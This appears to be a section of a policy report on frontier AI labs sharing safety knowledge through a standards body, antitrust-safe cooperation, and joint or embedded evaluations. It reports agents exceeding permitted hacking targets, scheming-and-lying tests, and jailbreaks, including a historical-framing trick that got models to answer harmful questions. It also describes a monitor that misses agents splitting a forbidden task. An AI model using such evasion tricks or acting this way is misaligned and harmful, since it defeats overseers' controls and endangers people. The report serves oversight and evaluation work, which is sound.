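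*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports do not explain how it would enforce these standards.

The labs are modeling their authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine those that break them. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The labs' authority would have no government oversight and no law behind it, so a lab that disliked its rules could presumably leave.

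The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for labs to coordinate, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was apparently no public sign of a launch by early December.

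Critics object to the companies regulating themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Gomez has a commercial reason to complain, because Cohere competes with those labs. But expensive testing rules would hurt smaller competitors most, so he may be right to worry.

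Even a well-run authority might do little to spread safety knowledge. A common standard for incident reports would make it easier to compare what went wrong at different labs, and a good standard might have made OpenAI record and escalate the warning signs in May. But press accounts of the plan do not mention passing the reports on to other labs. If only the authority's staff read them, other labs would learn no more from them than they do from reports to California.

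### Guidance from a public body

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* in October 2026, offers another way to spread safety knowledge between labs. The institute examines models from several labs and competes with none of them, so it is well placed to notice when two companies have made the same mistake. It can then recommend a better method to all developers, including those outside the Forum, without saying whose failure prompted the advice.

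Such guidance will usually arrive later than a private warning. The institute also has to leave out details that would help attackers and anything a lab disclosed in confidence, so much of what it knows about elicitation may stay with its own staff. But following public guidance has a legal advantage, because a lab can do it without making an agreement with a competitor.

### When cooperation could break the law

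Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these tests to several kinds of cooperation between labs.

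| What the labs do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or jointly build models for safety tests | Low; a court would probably allow it under the rule of reason |
| Exchange technical findings along with release dates or pricing plans | Higher, because this could help them coordinate commercially |
| Decide separately to pause development | Low, if there really is no agreement |
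| Each promise a shared auditor to pause if any lab's model fails a test | Considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| Agree with each other to pause development or delay a release | High; a court could treat it as illegal in itself |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

Almost all the safety knowledge that labs might want to exchange belongs in the first row, so the law is a much bigger obstacle to slowing down together than to sharing that knowledge. But Felstead points out that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they are unsure how regulators will see it, because an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing.

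Automation could move more exchanges into the second row. If labs do most of their research with models they never release, many of the lessons will come from those models. A competitor with access to one of these models could work out what its owner plans to sell next. Labs could reduce this risk by sharing only a warning and a test, without identifying the model or its release date, but the recipient might need some of the missing details to judge whether its own models have the same problem.

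A safety motive may not help labs much in court. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an unnamed antitrust expert warns that a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably bars judges from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against competitive harm. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work, but the Court rejected the argument. Labs might therefore do better to show that exchanging safety research improves their products or avoids duplicated work than to argue that it prevents a catastrophe.

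OpenAI's charter makes one of the most generous promises to share knowledge, but keeping it could conflict with competition law. The charter says that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but if it agreed terms with the other company, Felstead thinks a court might treat the agreement as a deal to limit output. The charter's suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is also too vague for anyone to know when the promise applies.

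### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Musk and Hassabis also publicly supported Amodei's proposals that day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for an exemption. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and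 Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs as evidence that the coordination began earlier. The statement acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global slowdown.

The suit does not concern the sharing of jailbreaks or incident reports. But much of the evidence described in the press consists of public statements about safety, and a company lawyer who reads it may want to approve every technical call with a rival. Such a rule would hinder informal conversations between researchers the most.

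The companies have received little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the companies' request a ruse but accept that safety talks could take place under a suitable structure.

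People use the word "exemption" for two very different things. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown, whereas a waiver for safety conversations could be limited to exchanging information. Labs that mainly want to learn from each other's failures would have an easier case to make if they kept their request for a waiver separate from the broader one.

### Possible remedies

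Felstead proposes four ways to make cooperation safer for the labs. Two need Congress.

The first is to extend a 1993 law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance can also limit what they owe if they lose an antitrust lawsuit to the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law probably already covers labs that design red-teaming protocols together or exchange technical benchmarks. The law doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover agreed pauses.

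The second is an exemption like the one Congress gave companies in 2015 for exchanging information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect any exchange of information or assistance intended to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The bill covers more than the Forum's three categories and could plausibly include alignment techniques. A company might also try to justify sharing its next release date by claiming that the date was relevant to a risk, but the draft would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

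The competition authorities could carry out the other two remedies on their own. The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines to replace the ones they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines presumed that some collaborations were lawful, such as those between companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. Neither test would help frontier labs much, because they are few and large, so new guidelines would have to mention safety research specifically.

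Labs could also describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say. Felstead suspects that labs had not asked by late 2025 partly because they feared it would decline to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and neither a letter nor new guidelines would prevent a private lawsuit like the subscribers'.

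Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

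Letters would have to come quickly to be useful, a point one of the Chamber's experts emphasized. Labs could avoid repeated waits by asking for a single letter covering a standing procedure, with a list of what staff may discuss and what they must leave out. Researchers who followed the procedure could then warn a rival of a new failure the same day, without asking the government each time.

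## Joint evaluations and outside assessors

Labs can also learn from each other by testing each other's models, which competition law probably allows. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025 and published the results that August. Labs can also learn through outside evaluators, some of whom work with several labs and can notice when two have the same problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

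Each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The table gives the main results that OpenAI (2025) reported, alongside its own models' scores.

| Test | How it worked | Result |
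|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | The model's instructions contained a password, and users tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Both companies' reasoning models resisted most attempts; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Facts without web access | Short questions and requests for biographies | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 got more right but also made more errors |
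| Scheming | 13 simulated tasks that tempted an agent to misbehave and lie about it, run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

The most useful finding for Anthropic was probably that its models often answered a harmful question if the user asked how people had done the same thing in the past. OpenAI's o3 usually resisted this trick. OpenAI published examples, so Anthropic's staff could see exactly how it worked.

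Anthropic found no severe misalignment in OpenAI's models. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that this help included detailed instructions for making drugs.

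### What they learned about their own tests

The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak test, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that the AI grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which bluntly refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to choose tenants and explained what fair housing law requires.

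The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss them because it gets used to how those models refuse.

Some of the tests also suited OpenAI's models better than Claude. In one, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. OpenAI's models can take a separate layer of developer instructions, which Claude did not have, so OpenAI left that layer out to make the comparison fairer. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Another lab that copied the test without knowing the layer had been left out could have underestimated how well OpenAI's models behave in real products.

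OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI learned more from the unusual subjects in Anthropic's tests, such as whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and spirituality and gratitude. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic making a similar point, that no single team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation.

The two labs therefore shared some evaluation know-how through the exercise, but some of the results were soon out of date because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

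### A second round that fell through

The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. They came close to a new agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that they began drawing up contracts, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

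Ehsan suggests some obstacles that could stop such a deal. A company that lets a rival probe its model shows the rival where the model is weak, and the rival could also train a cheaper model on its answers. These risks were small in 2025 because OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface that any customer could use. They would be much greater if the labs tested each other's unreleased models, which they would need to do to learn about the systems now doing AI research.

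Another obstacle is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the company's liability "would be enormous". This gives companies a reason to avoid receiving warnings from rivals by any route. Ehsan thinks a rule that made every lab take part would solve the problem, because no company could then avoid a written record by staying out.

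A lab can still test a rival's public models without the rival's agreement. Anthropic's free auditing tool, Petri, uses AI agents to build test environments for other models, and anyone can run it. But the rival may never learn the results unless the lab publishes or shares them.

### Governments testing the same model

Government institutes have also run joint tests, paying more attention to the methods than to the model being tested. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the newly formed International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The tests covered academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether the model made up facts that were not in a text it was given. The institutes found that small differences in their methods and in how they had optimised the model to run could change the results.

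If two labs report different rates of deception, the cause could be a difference in their test settings. Working side by side is one of the few ways to find out, since a tester may not think to mention a setting that seems unimportant. But Llama's weights were public, so the exercise could not show whether institutes would cooperate as easily over a company's secret model.

### How an evaluator carries know-how

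An outside evaluator can take a lesson from one lab to another without revealing secrets. Suppose it finds that one lab's monitor misses agents that split a forbidden task between them. It cannot tell a second lab which model did this or how the monitor works. But it can recreate the situation with a made-up task and files, then test whether the second lab's monitor misses it too. If it does, the second lab learns that it has the problem and gets a test for it.

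Before the 2025 exercise, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, helped OpenAI design its 13 scheming tasks. OpenAI then ran them on Claude, so Anthropic learned how its models did on tests that reflected Apollo's experience without hiring Apollo to test them.

Britain's AISI, a government evaluator, provided an even clearer example. On July 25, 2026, it began a hacking exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. On August 3 it told OpenAI that models from two labs had gone beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. It does not name the other lab, but Anthropic published its own account of Claude's behaviour in AISI's tests. AISI could warn both companies within days without showing either one the other's transcripts.

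Evaluators can also compare how labs work. METR's *Frontier risk report* of May 2026, for example, includes a statement from Google about how much it uses AI in its own coding. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detail on this subject. An evaluator that asks every lab the same questions can show which labs answer vaguely. It can also tell a lab that its practices are unusual, even if it cannot say what the other labs do.

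Confidentiality stops the evaluator from sharing much of the rest, such as results from an unreleased model or the training method that caused a problem. These are often what another lab most needs to judge whether it has the same problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that labs worry that embedded assessors, who work inside a company, will take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at more than one lab at a time.

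The second measure would protect secrets but also block much of the know-how. An evaluator could send different people to each lab, but they would have to explain what they had learned to their colleagues without revealing anything confidential, and tacit knowledge would be the hardest to pass on.

OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cool-off periods, which could act much like non-compete agreements. An assessor who had to wait several months before starting at another lab might arrive with outdated advice.

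### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's arrangement with METR grew out of earlier reviews of its documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. The company published METR's independent review alongside the report. A year later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

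OpenAI followed in November 2026 with four agreements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four assessors work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that affect what others can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
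| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Two public reports; OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
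| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR is the only one of these organisations with people inside both companies, so it is the best placed to carry lessons between them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have weaker rights to publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic keeps the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work.

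The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for the spread of safety knowledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They will be able to read that model's unedited reasoning. If they discover a new kind of deception in it, they can tell OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but they cannot publish the result. As labs do more of their research with internal models, a rule like this would keep more of assessors' findings from other labs.

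*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another term, which bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects readers from mistaken remarks and employees who speak too freely. But a company is unlikely to formally confirm a researcher's hunch about why a test failed, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that a paper leaves out.

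Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when OpenAI's limits have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the project. This disclosure helps another lab judge how far to trust a finding, though it won't help that lab reproduce the finding.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's six-person team has four months, but outside researchers fear that limited access could prevent it from reaching a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

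### Can a few people follow thousands of agents?

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as the company does. Automation could narrow the gap between them in an unwelcome way, by leaving the company's own researchers with less understanding of the work. An outside assessor might then be one of the few people whose full-time job is to understand the work and explain it to others.

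But six people cannot read much of what the agents produce. If each read 50 transcripts a day for 240 days a year, together they would read 72,000. That is about 0.015% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for incidents in 2026.

A random sample of 72,000 transcripts would still be enough to find common problems. The chance of seeing at least one example of a problem is about 1 − e^(−72,000 × f), where f is the share of transcripts that contain it.

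| How often the problem occurs | Expected examples in the sample | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 transcripts | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.072 | 7% |

The worst incidents are probably in the last row or below it. Anthropic's search found only four of the most serious kind. To find events that rare, assessors have to let AI systems choose what they read, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They also need to check whether those systems are missing things.

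But assessors do not need to follow all the research to be useful. METR's work at OpenAI covers a single training run, and Transluce is examining the tests but not every result they produce. An assessor who understands why one important test fails can explain the failure at another lab, even if nobody understands most of the agents' other work. The danger is choosing the wrong thing to examine, particularly if the lab chooses.

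An assessor who relies on an AI's summary of a thousand transcripts may know what went wrong without understanding it well enough to predict when it would happen again. Labs could easily check this by asking assessors to predict how a model will behave in a new test before anyone runs it. If their predictions were no better than those of someone who had read only the summary, the assessors would have little tacit knowledge to carry to another lab.

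### Consent, poaching and shared blind spots

Labs can refuse to take part. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent evaluators, but they still choose the evaluators.

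An evaluator that depends on a lab's permission may hesitate to criticise it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Transluce refuses payment from OpenAI for this reason, though it accepts free computing and equipment. Anthropic pays Accenture, but acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

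*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, defines four levels of assurance to make the quality of such checks easier to judge. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A six-week pilot would presumably rank near the bottom. These labels would stop a company from presenting a brief visit as a full audit, and customers or insurers could demand a higher level. But a company could still refuse to be audited unless the law required it.

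Better audits would not automatically spread more knowledge either, because an auditor could confirm that a lab's safety claims are true and then keep everything it learned confidential. Contracts would need to let evaluators reuse general methods and warn other clients about a type of failure without naming the lab where they found it. AISI's warning in August shows that this can work when the evaluator runs the test itself. It would be harder for an embedded assessor, because the host lab could argue that the failure reveals something about its training.

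Labs can also hire evaluators' staff. The hiring lab may learn a lot from the recruits' experience of other companies, but the other labs lose people who might have helped them too, and an evaluator with six people at a company would notice the loss of even one. A lab could also buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down. Cool-off periods can discourage poaching, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to send the same experienced people from one lab to the next.

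If every lab relied on the same evaluator, they could all have the same blind spots. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of dangerous behaviours. If their misses are independent, a lab that uses both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second test is a copy of the first, the lab will still miss 30%. Two tests based on the same evaluator's ideas would miss somewhere between 9% and 30%.

The 2025 exercise is good evidence for keeping some variety in the labs' tests. OpenAI's grader had trouble with Claude's more nuanced refusals, and Anthropic had thought of subjects that OpenAI had not. Labs could share descriptions of known failures while each writes its own tests, and could occasionally swap tests to see what their own had missed. Agents could write many of these tests cheaply, but if they were all copies of one model, the labs might still have the same blind spots.

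Labs might also be more willing to test each other's models if they could keep their tests secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to run private tests on private models. This could let a rival test an unreleased model without obtaining it. But a lab that never saw the questions would learn its model's score without learning how to write a better test.
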